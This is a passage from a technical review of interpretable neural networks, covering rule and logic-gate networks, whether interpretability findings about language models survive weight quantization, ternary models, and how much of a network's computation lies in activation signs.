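|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | truth tables, large | 68.7% | 42 | 4,893 |
| | truth tables, small | 66.4% | 13 | 155 |
| | linear rule model | 68.5% | 16 | 20 |
| Adult income | truth tables, large | 85.1% | 288 | 22,896 |
| | truth tables, small | 84.2% | 130 | 673 |
| | linear rule model | 85.2% | 16 | 23 |
| Credit risk | truth tables, large | 73.3% | 807 | 103,763 |
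| | truth tables, small | 72.7% | 82 | 574 |
| | linear rule model | 73.2% | 104 | 104 |

The linear rule model is about as accurate as the large truth-table version and roughly 250 to 1,000 times smaller. Benamira and colleagues acknowledge that it offers a better trade-off, but note that it can't handle more than two classes and failed on their largest datasets. *A New Interpretable Neural Network-Based Rule Model for Healthcare Decision Making* (Benamira, Guérand and Peyrin, 2023) reports results on two of those datasets. The network had 1,064 rules for lung cancer data with 20,530 features, and 9,472 rules for melanoma data with 23,689 features. The melanoma network has too many rules for a person to take in, and it scored only 0.2 percentage points higher than a plain linear model (83.5% versus 83.3%).

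The shortest rule sets are also not quite exact. Benamira and colleagues delete a filter if its outputs are at least 90% correlated with another's, and replace it with the other filter or its negation. Together with the simplification above, this reduced the total size of the rules on the Adult data from 909 to 673, and accuracy fell from 84.6% to 84.2%. The resulting rules therefore differ slightly from the trained network. This doesn't matter if the rules are deployed in place of the network, but it does if they are used to explain it.

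### Choosing few inputs during training

The filters in the truth-table networks above read neighboring features, even though the order of columns in a data table is usually arbitrary. *TT-SPARSE* (Soegeng, Modi and Peyrin, 2026) lets each unit learn which k inputs to read. The forward pass uses only the k inputs with the highest scores. The backward pass uses a smooth version of this choice, so that inputs outside the top k can still move up. Each unit compares a weighted sum of its chosen inputs with a threshold. After training, the program lists all 2ᵏ input combinations for each unit and simplifies them into rules with the Quine–McCluskey method. The final layer takes a weighted sum of the outputs of these rules and the original features.

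The table below compares this model with TabM, a leading neural network for tabular data. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

| Dataset | AUC, rules | Average number of literals | AUC, TabM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 0.931 | 11 | 0.924 |
| Diabetes | 0.821 | 14 | 0.796 |
| Reoffending | 0.730 | 9 | 0.731 |
| Income | 0.915 | 152 | 0.923 |
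| Forest cover | 0.855 | 194 | 0.980 |
| Road safety | 0.776 | 236 | 0.885 |

Short rules match the neural network on the first three datasets. On the last two, the rules are long and still much less accurate. Soegeng and colleagues disclose that they are all affiliated with a company that uses the model commercially.

Their experiments also support building readability in from the start. When they trained units with access to all inputs and pruned them afterwards, the heart disease model needed 155 literals and its AUC fell to 0.902. The pruned diabetes model had only 17 literals, but its AUC was 0.676. They explain that a network trained without a limit on each unit's inputs spreads information over all its connections, so pruning destroys what it has learned. Storing functions as tables is not enough to make a network readable. Lookup networks, which tolerated many bit flips in the previous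 section, needed 1,358 literals on the reoffending data and had an AUC of only 0.663.

Much of the brevity comes from ignoring truth-table rows. Soegeng and colleagues ignore every input combination that doesn't appear in the training data, while Benamira and colleagues' example ignored only impossible ones. For units with six inputs, ignoring the unseen combinations reduces the average rule from 19.2 literals to 7.1. The simplified rule agrees with the trained unit on all the training data, but it may give a different answer for a new person with an unusual combination of features. The rules are therefore not guaranteed to match the network exactly, although they can still serve as a model in their own right.

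### Networks of two-input gates

Felix Petersen and colleagues introduced differentiable logic gate networks in 2022. Each unit takes two input bits and, after training, computes one of the 16 possible two-input functions, such as "and", "or" and exclusive-or. A single unit can therefore compute exclusive-or, which took three units in the BNN of the first section.

Training a gate by gradient descent requires versions of the logic functions that accept any inputs a and b between 0 and 1. "And" becomes ab, "or" becomes a + b − ab, and exclusive-or becomes a + b − 2ab. During training, each gate outputs a weighted average of all 16 functions, with learned weights that add up to 1. After training, it keeps only the function with the largest weight.

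Suppose a unit has a weight of 0.6 on "and", 0.3 on "or" and 0.1 on exclusive-or. For the inputs 1 and 0, these functions give 0, 1 and 1, so the unit outputs 0.4 during training. After training, the unit keeps only "and", the function with the largest weight, and outputs 0. Differences like this can add up over many layers, so the final network may behave differently from the one that training optimized.

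In the original design, the connections are random and fixed. *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks for Tabular Regression* (Yue and Jha, 2025) uses a version that also learns which two inputs each gate reads and which thresholds turn numerical features into bits. For classification, the last layer has a group of gates for each class, and the network predicts the class whose group has the most gates switched on.

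### From digits to photographs

Brändle, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *From MNIST to ImageNet*, tested how well logic gate networks handle many classes. Their standard network had six layers of 64,000 gates. On black-and-white images from several datasets similar to MNIST, it was about as accurate as an ordinary network with three layers of 512 units. With 27 classes, the logic gate network reached 93.3% accuracy and the ordinary one reached 92.4%. With 67 classes, the figures were 83.4% and 83.5%. A convolutional logic gate network reached 88.3%.

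These results depended heavily on the temperature, a number that divides the class counts before they are converted to probabilities during training. With 67 classes, accuracy ranged from 57% to 83% depending on the temperature. The figures above use the best temperature for each number of classes, which somewhat favors the logic gate networks.

They did worse on ImageNet photographs reduced to 32 × 32 pixels. With 256,000 gates per layer, they came close to the ordinary network for up to 100 classes but fell behind with more, and doubling the number of gates hardly helped. One likely reason is that each gate has only two inputs, so after six layers an output gate depends on at most 2⁶ = 64 of the 9,216 bits that encode each photograph, or 0.7%. With more layers, each output gate could depend on more bits, but training would be harder.

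Adding more gates to each layer has its own problem, which is redundancy. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks*, studied convolutional versions, in which small trees of gates replace filters. They measured how much two trees differ by comparing the truth tables of matching gates. "Or" and exclusive-or, for example, differ in one row of four. As the number of trees in the first layer rose from 128 to 512, the average difference between trees fell from 3.05 rows to 1.86, and accuracy stopped improving.

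Their solution divides the gates into groups and uses a small logic circuit to choose one group for each image. This raised accuracy from 68.6% to 70.3% on CIFAR-10, and from 10.6% to 13.4% on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs. Larger convolutional logic gate networks had already reached 86.3% on CIFAR-10, according to Yue and Jha. Park and colleagues say that logic gate networks remain less accurate than standard convolutional networks and transformers.

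### Learning from an ordinary network

Another way to improve a logic gate network is distillation, which trains a "student" network to match the probabilities that a "teacher" network assigns to each class. These carry more information than the correct label alone. Suh and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, tried this on 20 tabular datasets, with an ordinary network as the teacher. They measured accuracy as an average over the classes, so that rare classes count as much as common ones:

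| Dataset | Logic network alone | Best distilled version | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver disease | 59.4% | 74.9% | 79.3% |
| Heart disease | 79.7% | 86.6% | 83.8% |
| Letters | 72.6% | 75.5% | 97.0% |
| Pancreatic cancer | 56.4% | 56.8% | 83.7% |
| Stroke | 77.3% | 75.4% | 94.9% |

The largest gain was 15.5 points, on liver disease. The "best version" is whichever of four versions has the highest test accuracy, so choosing it exaggerates the benefit. The version with the best average rank, which uses the teacher only while learning the connections, raised accuracy on 11 datasets and lowered it on seven.

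On pancreatic cancer, the distilled network and its teacher are 27 points apart, so the student's rules explain only the student and can't be a faithful account of how the teacher works.

### Can people read these models?

Most of these comparisons use the number of rules or literals as a stand-in for readability. Soegeng and colleagues interpret a 2019 study by Lage and colleagues as suggesting that people can't make practical sense of rule sets with a complexity above 50. If complexity is measured by the average number of literals, the versions of Soegeng and colleagues' models reported as the best trade-offs meet that standard on only eight of the 28 datasets tested.

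A limit of this kind also depends on the notation. For example, "at least 5 of these 10" takes 1,260 literals to write as a set of plain rules but only ten conditions to write as a count. Establishing which form people understand better takes an experiment in which they use the rules, for instance to predict what the model will do, rather than a formula for complexity.

Adding up votes makes even short rules harder to use as explanations. Suh and Jha trace one prediction from a hepatitis model that uses four blood measurements. A patient gets eight votes for "disease" and seven for "healthy", and they explain the result by the conditions behind the eight votes: a level of the enzyme ALP above 40.62, AST of at most 55.09 and GGT of at most about 36. This explanation leaves out the seven votes for "healthy" and doesn't establish that the three conditions guarantee the prediction, which could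 depend on the fourth measurement. In a network this small, testing every combination of conditions would show whether they do. The rules are still useful to an expert, who could ask why an AST level of at most 55 counts towards disease when liver damage usually raises it.

The image networks are harder to interpret. In the six-layer network of Brändle and colleagues, an output gate depends on at most 63 gates, including itself, so a patient person could work out what it computes. But each of the ten digit classes has 6,400 output gates, and the prediction depends on how many of them are on. When Brändle and colleagues randomly removed output gates from networks trained with a high temperature, accuracy declined smoothly as more were removed. This suggests that the evidence for each digit is spread thinly over thousands of gates, and that reading a few of them would reveal little about why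 the network chose a particular digit.

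## Whether explanations of a language model survive quantization

Exact logical methods need units that output bits, which widely used language models lack even when each weight is stored in 4 bits. Quantized models are nonetheless very common. In *Saying, Not Knowing*, Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026) counted more than 200,000 models on Hugging Face in GGUF, a file format for running models on personal computers, and noted that the popular program Ollama downloads 4-bit versions of several well-known models by default. However, interpretability researchers usually study the 16-bit originals. If quantization changes a model's internal computation, their findings may not be true of the version people run.

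### Rounded weights, nearly continuous activations

The usual way to quantize a language model is to round its weights after training and change nothing else. Its hidden units still output 16-bit numbers, which have up to 65,536 possible values, so there is no single other value to which an experimenter can flip a unit. Attention uses exponentials to weight each word's contribution, and normalization divides by the size of a whole vector of activations, so a solver would need formulas for all of this arithmetic. Llama-3.1-8B also has about 4,000 times as many weights as the larger network of Jia and Rinard, which they could verify only after training it to have simple constraints.

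The simplest quantization method is round-to-nearest. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, rounds the weights into each unit to b bits as follows:

1. Divide the largest absolute weight by 2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1 to get the scale.
2. Divide every weight by the scale and round to the nearest whole number.
3. Store the whole numbers and the scale. Multiplying them gives the weights that the model computes with.

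Take the weights (0.70, −0.33, 0.12, −0.04) and the input (1, 2, 0, 2):

| Precision | Stored whole numbers | Weights used | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.70, −0.33, 0.12, −0.04 | −0.04 |
| 8 bits | 127, −60, 22, −7 | 0.70, −0.331, 0.121, −0.039 | −0.039 |
| 4 bits | 7, −3, 1, 0 | 0.70, −0.30, 0.10, 0 | +0.10 |
| 2 bits | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.70, 0, 0, 0 | +0.70 |

At 4 bits, no weight moves by more than 0.04, but the sum still changes sign. At 2 bits, only the largest weight remains.

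A single large weight makes the rounding steps coarse for all the others that share its scale, so practical methods often give each group of 64 or 128 weights its own scale. GPTQ, a common method, also chooses the rounded values to keep each layer's outputs close to the originals. The 4-bit format NF4 spaces its levels unevenly to suit the typical distribution of weights.

### Features that blur while perplexity barely moves

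A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few learned features, which researchers try to match to concepts. Duan took published autoencoders for two models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and ran the same text through the original and rounded versions of each model, keeping the autoencoder fixed. For each feature that was active on more than 0.1% of tokens, Duan calculated the correlation between its activations in the two versions. A feature "survived" if the correlation was above 0.9.

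The table compares survival with the change in perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, for which lower is better.

| Bits | Pythia: features surviving | Pythia: perplexity | Gemma: features surviving | Gemma: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | +1.0% | 99.1% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 86.3% | +2.3% | 81.3% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 62.4% | +14.7% | 51.3% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 38.0% | +71.2% | 27.7% | +17.7% |
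| 4 | 14.5% | +371% | 12.4% | +46.1% |

At 7 bits, Gemma's perplexity improved even though nearly a fifth of its features fell below the threshold. Perplexity alone would have made this setting look harmless.

The improvement itself is doubtful. The unquantized Gemma had a perplexity of 459 in this test, while Pythia, with about a thirtieth of the parameters, had about 68. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the models divide text into tokens differently and Gemma was tested on shorter passages. But a perplexity this high suggests that Gemma wasn't running under normal conditions. With longer passages, its perplexity fell to 46, and rounding to 7 bits still improved it by 6.5%.

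Most of the features that didn't survive were degraded rather than lost. At 6 bits, none of Gemma's features had a correlation below 0.5. The survival rate depends on the threshold. For Pythia at 6 bits, it is 80% with a threshold of 0.8 and 44% with 0.95. Features with high peak activations survived most often. In Gemma at 6 bits, 92% of the quarter with the highest peaks survived, compared with 5% of the quarter with the lowest.

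The 4-bit row doesn't represent the 4-bit models people use, because its rounding method raised Gemma's perplexity by 46%, while better methods usually cause little loss on standard benchmarks. Duan measured only correlations and didn't test whether the altered features still had the same effect on the output.

### Steering directions and neuron counts

Steering experiments test how a vector affects a model's output by adding it to the hidden state as the model writes. The vector is usually the difference between the model's average activations on two sets of examples, such as positive and negative sentences. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) computed such vectors separately at 16, 8 and 4 bits for four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Cosine similarity to the 16-bit vector (1 means identical directions) ranged from 0.989 to 0.998 at 8 bits and from 0.945 to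 0.990 at 4 bits, where the lowest value corresponds to an angle of about 19 degrees.

Quantization can make a model less capable even when a direction stays stable. Without steering, the 4-bit version of Mistral-7B solved 36.5% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 54.5% at 16 bits.

Bhandari and Wade recomputed each vector on the quantized model, so they didn't test whether the original vector would still work. Makarov (2026) tested this kind of transfer in *One Vector or Many?*, using a more flexible method that pushes different tokens in different directions. In 8-bit and 4-bit versions of Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B, strong steering with this method removed 88% to 92% of toxic output. At 4 bits, toxicity was not significantly higher when the method was fitted on the 16-bit model than when it was refitted on the quantized one. However, the margin of error includes a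 possible increase of up to 14% of the toxicity that ordinary steering leaves behind.

Duan and Makarov both used Gemma-2-2B, but their results don't conflict. A steering vector averages over many examples, which cancels much of the error on individual tokens, while Duan's correlations include that error. Makarov also quantized with NF4 instead of plain rounding.

Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, used coarser measures to compare six models at 16, 8 and 4 bits and found no drastic change. The share of "dead" neurons, whose activations stay near zero on every example, hardly changed. In the first layer of OPT-6.7B, it was between 23.3% and 23.5% at all three precisions. Average confidence usually changed little, though it fell by 13% for the 4-bit Llama-2-7B on a toxicity task. Redundancy, measured by the number of strongly correlated neuron pairs,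 was higher in the 16-bit Phi-2 than in its quantized versions but barely changed in Llama-2-7B.

They also counted salient neurons, those with attribution scores above 80% of the highest in their layer, on a set of yes-or-no questions. At 4 bits, the count rose from 966 to 1,104 in Phi-2 and fell from 1,487 to 1,113 in Mistral-7B. In Mistral's first layer alone, it fell from 513 to 142, a large drop. Even a stable count would be weak evidence that explanations survive quantization, because the quantized model could have the same number of salient neurons but entirely different ones.

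### Weakened signals and broken computation

In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) investigated why quantized models forget facts. They applied GPTQ to Llama-3.1-8B and three other models of similar size, and tested them with prompts such as "The capital of [X] is". Of the 7,777 prompts that Llama completed correctly at 16 bits, the 4-bit version failed on 2,116, or 27%. The other models lost about 12%. At 2 bits, accuracy fell to zero.

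To locate the damage, they copied hidden states from the 16-bit model into the quantized one as both ran on the same prompt. At 4 bits, copying an early layer's state at the last token of the subject made the right answer much more likely, so the later layers could still use the information when they received it. At 2 bits, the same copy had little effect.

The feed-forward layers also changed more at 2 bits than at 4. Each neuron in these layers has a gate that depends strongly on the sign of a weighted sum. At 2 bits, more than 30% of these sums changed sign, as the sum in the worked example did, and the most active neurons were mostly different from those in the original model. At 4 bits, the signs were mostly stable, and even for forgotten facts, the layers' outputs had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the originals.

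Zhou and colleagues call the 4-bit failure signal degradation and the 2-bit failure computation collapse. Repairs without retraining helped only with the first. Keeping the most vulnerable layers or weights at higher precision recovered 34% to 68% of the facts lost at 4 bits, depending on the model. Also amplifying the most confident intermediate prediction raised this to 64% to 81%. These rates cover only facts that the 4-bit model got wrong, so they don't count any correct answers that the repairs made wrong. Rounding just Llama's first layer to 2 bits lost 35% of the facts that had survived 4-bit quantization.

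Zhou and colleagues set hidden states to zero and found that the 4-bit model depended on the same token and layers as the original, even for facts the 4-bit model got wrong. An explanation of where a model processes a fact can therefore survive quantization even when the model's answer becomes wrong.

### Whether larger models are safer to compress

Self-repair, which the Hydra effect describes, can hide damage from quantization. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, studied attention heads that help a model complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They measured how far the model's score for "Mary" exceeded its score for "John". Damaging these heads reduces their direct contribution to this lead, but other parts of the model may make up some of the loss:

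harm to the output = loss from the damaged heads − repair by the rest of the model

Rounding ten of the heads in Pythia-410M to 4 bits with a deliberately poor method reduced the heads' contribution by 1.70 but the lead by only 0.54, so the rest of the model compensated for 68% of the loss. Some of this kind of compensation comes from heads that normally suppress the predicted name, and suppress it less when the signal for it is weaker.

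Larger models repaired less. With a better rounding method, the share of the loss that reached the output rose from 55% in Pythia-410M to 91% in Pythia-12B, though not steadily.

Other researchers found that larger models tolerate quantization better. Singh and colleagues asked 27 quantized models, with 0.35 to 14 billion parameters, to define 429 rare words. At about 2.6 bits per weight, every model below 2 billion parameters gave 20% to 67% fewer correct definitions than its own baseline, while most models above 3 billion kept nearly all of theirs. One small model still wrote fluent sentences containing "dirge" but no longer identified it as an English word. *Through a Compressed Lens* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also found that quantization reduced factual recall more in the smaller models of a family.

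These results are compatible. Gupta and colleagues damaged a few chosen heads and compared how much of the damage each model repaired, whereas the other researchers quantized whole models. A larger model may initially suffer less damage and still repair a smaller share of it. Ordinary quantization would also include the heads that suppress the predicted name, which Gupta and colleagues left unquantized.

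### The same prediction with a different explanation

Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026), in *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, compared explanations directly, but in image classifiers rather than language models. They rounded the weights of five convolutional networks to 8 and 4 bits and used LIME and Grad-CAM to make heatmaps of the image regions behind each prediction. LIME alters parts of the image and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions, while Grad-CAM uses gradients at the last convolutional layer.

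| Network | LIME, 8 bits | LIME, 4 bits | Grad-CAM, 8 bits | Grad-CAM, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.977 | 0.975 |
| VGG19 | 0.963 | 0.831 | 0.982 | 0.958 |
| ResNet18 | 0.825 | 0.556 | 0.878 | 0.715 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.384 | 0.284 | 0.811 | 0.748 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.228 | 0.109 | 0.670 | 0.593 |

The figures are average correlations with the heatmaps of the full-precision network. EfficientNet-B0 kept competitive accuracy at 8 bits, but its LIME heatmaps had little in common with the originals.

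The outputs changed more than "same predictions" suggests. In one example, EfficientNet-B0's confidence fell from 0.924 to 0.539 at 8 bits. Rabbi and colleagues also don't report how much LIME's heatmaps vary between two runs on the same network. Such random variation could account for part of the low figures, but DenseNet161's near-perfect correlations make it unlikely to explain them fully.

They then tested faithfulness by removing the regions that a heatmap ranked highest, or revealing them on a blurred image, and recording the network's confidence. By this test, the quantized networks' heatmaps were about as faithful as those of the original networks. So a heatmap made for the full-precision network can be wrong about the quantized one, but quantization did not make the networks harder to explain with new heatmaps.

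Language models can also change without a visible drop in their scores. Rababah, Akcora and Leung (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, measured the overlap between the questions a model answers correctly before and after quantization, and found changes that accuracy and perplexity don't capture. Singh and colleagues cite a study of social bias in 50 quantized models in which up to 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased while the overall score stayed the same. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) asked models which parts of the input had mattered to their answers, and found that these explanations became less faithful on average after quantization, especially in smaller models.

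### Bit width, method or metric?

The studies disagree most at 4 bits:

| Study | Method | What it measures | Result at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duan | round-to-nearest | each feature's activations, token by token | 12–15% of features survive |
| Bhandari and Wade | NF4 | direction of steering vectors | cosine similarity of 0.945–0.990 |
| Singh and Sajjad | NF4 | number of dead and salient neurons | dead: almost unchanged; salient: −25% to +14% |
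| Zhou and colleagues | GPTQ | processing of facts | same locations, weaker signal |
| Rabbi and colleagues | GPFQ, image networks | heatmaps | LIME correlation of 0.11–0.98 |

The choice of metric explains much of this. Counts and averages stay stable because many individual changes cancel out, while measures that follow one feature or one prediction show those changes. The quantization method also matters, because Duan's simple rounding did more damage than deployed 4-bit methods normally do. Measuring autoencoder features under GPTQ or NF4 would separate the two effects, but none of these studies did so.

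Bit width better explains the results at the extremes. Almost all features and steering directions in language models survive at 8 bits, though Singh and Sajjad found that Phi-2 lost 17% of its accuracy on a sentiment task at that width. Zhou and colleagues' 2-bit models were useless, while Singh and colleagues' larger models worked at 2.6 bits with a method that keeps sensitive parts at higher precision. Perplexity doesn't reliably show which models are safe either. It rose 45% in one of those low-bit models and 48% in another, but the first lost 4% of its definitions and the second lost 44%.

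Nearly all of this work leaves activations at 16 bits. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) examines 4-bit activations on retrieval tasks and finds that perplexity understates the damage from quantization.

It is safest to repeat an analysis on the quantized model, and the same tools run on it. *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026) examines models that had picked up a preference from training data with no obvious connection to it. Rounding to 8 bits changed nothing, and rounding to 2 bits broke the models. At 4 bits, the models stayed fluent but the preference shifted, so an audit of the 16-bit version would have described the deployed 4-bit model incorrectly.

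### Models that are ternary from the start

A natively ternary model such as BitNet b1.58 has no separate 16-bit original, so researchers can study the deployed model directly. During training, the program divides each weight by the average absolute weight in its matrix and rounds the result to the nearest of −1, 0 and +1. If the four example weights were a whole matrix, they would become +1, −1, 0 and 0. In an early online discussion, *Supposing the 1bit LLM paper pans out*, one writer expected such weights to be much easier to interpret than real numbers.

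No published study appears to have identified features or circuits in BitNet b1.58 or any other trained ternary language model. The closest work is *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (Li, 2024), which trained one-layer transformers on a toy task, adding two numbers modulo 113. Ordinary transformers learn to do this by turning the numbers into rotations and combining them. The binary and ternary networks learned a similar method, not the simpler, discrete procedure Li had hoped for. Extra noise made them harder to interpret, especially the binary ones. The experiment covers only one task, and Li left the input and output layers unrounded.

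Another toy study, *Toy models of superposition what about BitNets*, found that BitNet-style layers pack several features into shared units much as ordinary layers do.

The only evidence on trained ternary language models is statistics about their weights. *TernaryLM* (2026) reports that 60% to 62% of weights are zero in the middle layers of its model, compared with 45% to 55% in the early and late layers. A company blog post, Divinci AI's *When the Circuit Dissolves*, claims that low-bit models lose the internal structure of 16-bit ones. In BitNet b1.58 2B4T, the 64 strongest directions in a weight matrix account for about 11% of its variance, compared with about 85% in the 16-bit models. But the post includes no circuit analysis of BitNet, and an update reports that variance is spread just as evenly in three models with 4-bit or 8-bit weights. The post also groups gpt-oss-120b with the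 16-bit models, although that model's expert blocks have 4-bit weights, so low precision alone can't explain the difference in spread.

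## How much of a continuous network's computation lies in its signs

Every continuous activation contains one bit, its sign, although rounding a language model's weights doesn't make the activations themselves binary. If the signs determined nearly everything a network does, researchers could study continuous networks much as they study BNNs. Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Sign Code* that the signs come close to doing this in large image classifiers.

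### Splitting an activation into sign and magnitude

A hidden unit's output h is its sign S, which is −1 or +1, multiplied by its magnitude M, which is never negative:

h = S × M

The split is most useful when the activation function keeps the sign of the weighted sum, as ReLU, GELU, SiLU and tanh do. GELU and SiLU are smooth versions of ReLU that let small negative values through. ReLU outputs zero for every negative sum, and Göring and colleagues count zero as −1, so a ReLU unit's sign is +1 when it is on and −1 when it is off.

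The sign code is the list of the signs of all hidden units on a given input. In a ReLU network, this is the on-off pattern, which divides the input space into regions. Within each region, the network's output is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The output can therefore vary within a region, whereas the sign networks of Leblanc and Germain give one constant prediction per region. The magnitudes of the ReLU network's hidden units carry information about where in the region the input lies.

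Verification researchers already use these patterns. Geng and colleagues, cited by Göring and colleagues, found partial sign codes in ReLU networks that were typical of a class, and verified that every input matching such a code gets the same label. A verified code resembles a sufficient set of input values, but it constrains hidden units instead of inputs.

### Reading the class from the last layer

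Göring and colleagues first tested how much information the signs contain. For each test image, they took the signs of the last hidden layer, found the 15 training images whose signs differed from these in the fewest places, and classified the test image by a vote among their labels. The vote uses no magnitudes, earlier layers or output weights.

They trained 540 networks, one for each combination of three architectures (feedforward, residual and vision transformer), four activation functions, three datasets, five training-set sizes and three random seeds. The vote was about as accurate as the networks, with no consistent difference between activation functions. These networks were all fairly large. In a separate test of many widths and depths, the gap in accuracy between the vote and the network fell below 3 percentage points only when the network was both wide and deep.

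In feedforward networks with about 80% accuracy, assigning each image to the class with the nearest average activation was at most 60% to 70% accurate, so the images of a class had not converged on nearly the same activations, as they can late in training. Such convergence could have explained the result, because almost any method of reading the last layer would then work.

As with extracted rules, the vote and the network can be equally accurate but disagree on individual images. Equal accuracy also doesn't show that the magnitudes contain little information. In a ReLU network, a magnitude of zero means that the unit is off, so the magnitudes alone determine the entire sign code.

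### Randomizing magnitudes and flipping signs

To find out what the networks use, Göring and colleagues intervened on the hidden units in two ways:

1. **Sign flips.** They chose units at random in every hidden layer, reversed their signs and kept their magnitudes. Later layers then recomputed their values from the altered ones.
2. **Magnitude replacement.** They recorded every sign in a normal run, then replaced the magnitudes of randomly chosen units with random numbers unrelated to the image. At every later layer, they restored the recorded signs.

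They tried both interventions on feedforward networks that read house numbers in photographs (the SVHN dataset) and on the residual network ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10. Flipping 20% of the signs reduced accuracy to about 10%, which is chance level, with both architectures and all four activation functions. The residual networks still had 93% to 95% accuracy after every magnitude was replaced.

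The feedforward networks lost more, and how much more depended on the activation function. The table shows these losses together with each function's output for weighted sums of +1 and −1.

| Activation | Output for +1 | Output for −1 | Average of the two | Accuracy lost with random magnitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | about 36 points |
| GELU | 0.84 | −0.16 | 0.34 | about 34 points |
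| SiLU | 0.73 | −0.27 | 0.23 | about 32 points |
| tanh | 0.76 | −0.76 | 0 | about 2 points |

Göring and colleagues attribute the losses to the asymmetry in the fourth column. Random magnitudes make a unit's negative outputs as large on average as its positive ones. This is normal for tanh, but a ReLU unit that is off should output zero, and the replacement as defined would give it a random negative output. The asymmetry ranks the four functions correctly by loss but doesn't predict the size of the losses well, since it falls by more than half between ReLU and SiLU while the loss changes by only 4 points.

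They attribute the residual networks' resilience to skip connections, which carry a layer's values past the next few layers. Another possible reason is that ResNet-18 averages each channel over all image positions before the output layer, which would cancel much of the random variation.

### Why the two interventions are hard to compare

Restoring the signs can hide a network's use of magnitudes, because some of those signs may have been computed from magnitudes. Suppose a second-layer unit subtracts the output of one first-layer unit from the output of another. If it subtracts 0.5 from 2.0, the result is 1.5 and its sign is +1. If it subtracts 2.0 from 0.5, the result is −1.5 and its sign is −1. Both first-layer signs are +1 in each case, so the magnitudes alone determine the second-layer sign. An experimenter who randomizes the first-layer magnitudes but restores the second-layer sign would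 miss this dependence.

The restored signs matter even more when every magnitude is random. The output layer of a feedforward network receives only the last hidden layer's values, each of which is now a recorded sign multiplied by a random number, so nothing from the earlier layers of the altered run reaches the output. Randomizing every layer is therefore equivalent to randomizing only the last hidden layer, and tests only whether the output layer can identify the class from that layer's recorded signs.

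Sign flips, by contrast, spread from layer to layer. The unit in the earlier example has 100 inputs of ±1, a sum of 10 and a threshold of 0. If each input flips with a probability of 20%, the sum averages 6 with a standard deviation of 8, and the unit's sign is wrong about 19% of the time. The experiment then flips that sign with a probability of 20%, which raises the chance of a wrong sign to about 31%. If all units were like this one and their errors were independent, about 38% of signs would be wrong one layer later. At 50%, the signs would contain no information. Much of the collapse may therefore come from errors that accumulate across layers.

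Göring and colleagues describe magnitude replacement as a test of what remains when the signs are held fixed, and note that if the magnitude changes were allowed to propagate, they would flip later signs too. This is a good reason to separate the two effects, but it also means the magnitudes help compute the sign code. Their results support the claim that the final signs are nearly enough to determine the class, but not the stronger claim that the network computes mainly with signs.

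A further problem with ReLU units is that reversing the sign of a unit's output never switches the unit on or off, even though the on-off pattern is what the sign code is supposed to represent. An active unit that outputs 2 would instead output −2, which no ReLU unit ever produces, and an inactive unit would stay at zero. Switching a unit on would require choosing a magnitude for it, which isn't necessary in a BNN. A flip in a BNN can also create a state that no input produces, but each unit still takes one of its normal values.

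### Replacing magnitudes with their averages

The mathematical part of the paper concerns the last hidden layer. The network's score for class c is the sum over its d units, plus a bias b:

score = Σ wⱼSⱼMⱼ + b

Göring and colleagues replace each magnitude with μⱼ(Sⱼ), the unit's average magnitude over all inputs that give it that sign. This splits the score into two parts:

- sign-only score: Σ wⱼSⱼμⱼ(Sⱼ) + b
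- residual: Σ wⱼSⱼ(Mⱼ − μⱼ(Sⱼ))

For example, suppose a unit has an output weight of 0.5 and an average magnitude of 1.0 when its sign is +1. If it outputs 1.4 on an image, it contributes 0.5 to the sign-only score and 0.2 to the residual. Images with the same last-layer signs have the same sign-only score, so any difference between their total scores comes from the residual.

The sign-only scores pick the same class as the full network unless the total residual is large enough to reverse the winning class's lead. If each unit adds an average of m to this lead, the lead from d units is d × m. The units' residuals tend to cancel because some are positive and some are negative, so their typical total grows only as √d × σ, where σ is the typical size of one unit's residual. With m = 0.1 and σ = 1, the lead and the typical total residual are both 10 in a layer of 100 units. In a layer of 10,000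 units, the lead is 1,000 and the typical total residual is 100.

The units must also favor the right class on average, so width alone isn't enough. In networks with one hidden layer, the residual was usually several times larger than the lead, even with 4,096 units. Deeper networks had more consistent votes. In the wide, deep networks where the signs worked best, the sign-only scores disagreed with the full network on fewer than 10% of images, and an explanation based only on these signs could be wrong about the network on those images.

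The paper also proves an upper bound on this disagreement. For each image, Z is the ratio of the sign-only lead to the typical residual, taken for the competing class where that ratio is smallest. The share of images on which the two disagree is at most (C − 1) times the average of 1/Z², where C is the number of classes. With ten classes, the bound is 9% if Z = 10 for every image. If Z is 3 or less for every image, the bound is at least 100% and therefore uninformative.

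The median Z was about 10 in the best SiLU networks but only about 0.5 in tanh networks, and it was often low in residual networks. Yet tanh and residual networks tolerated random magnitudes best, so the theory doesn't explain the most striking experimental results. Göring and colleagues regard the interventions as stronger evidence for these networks.

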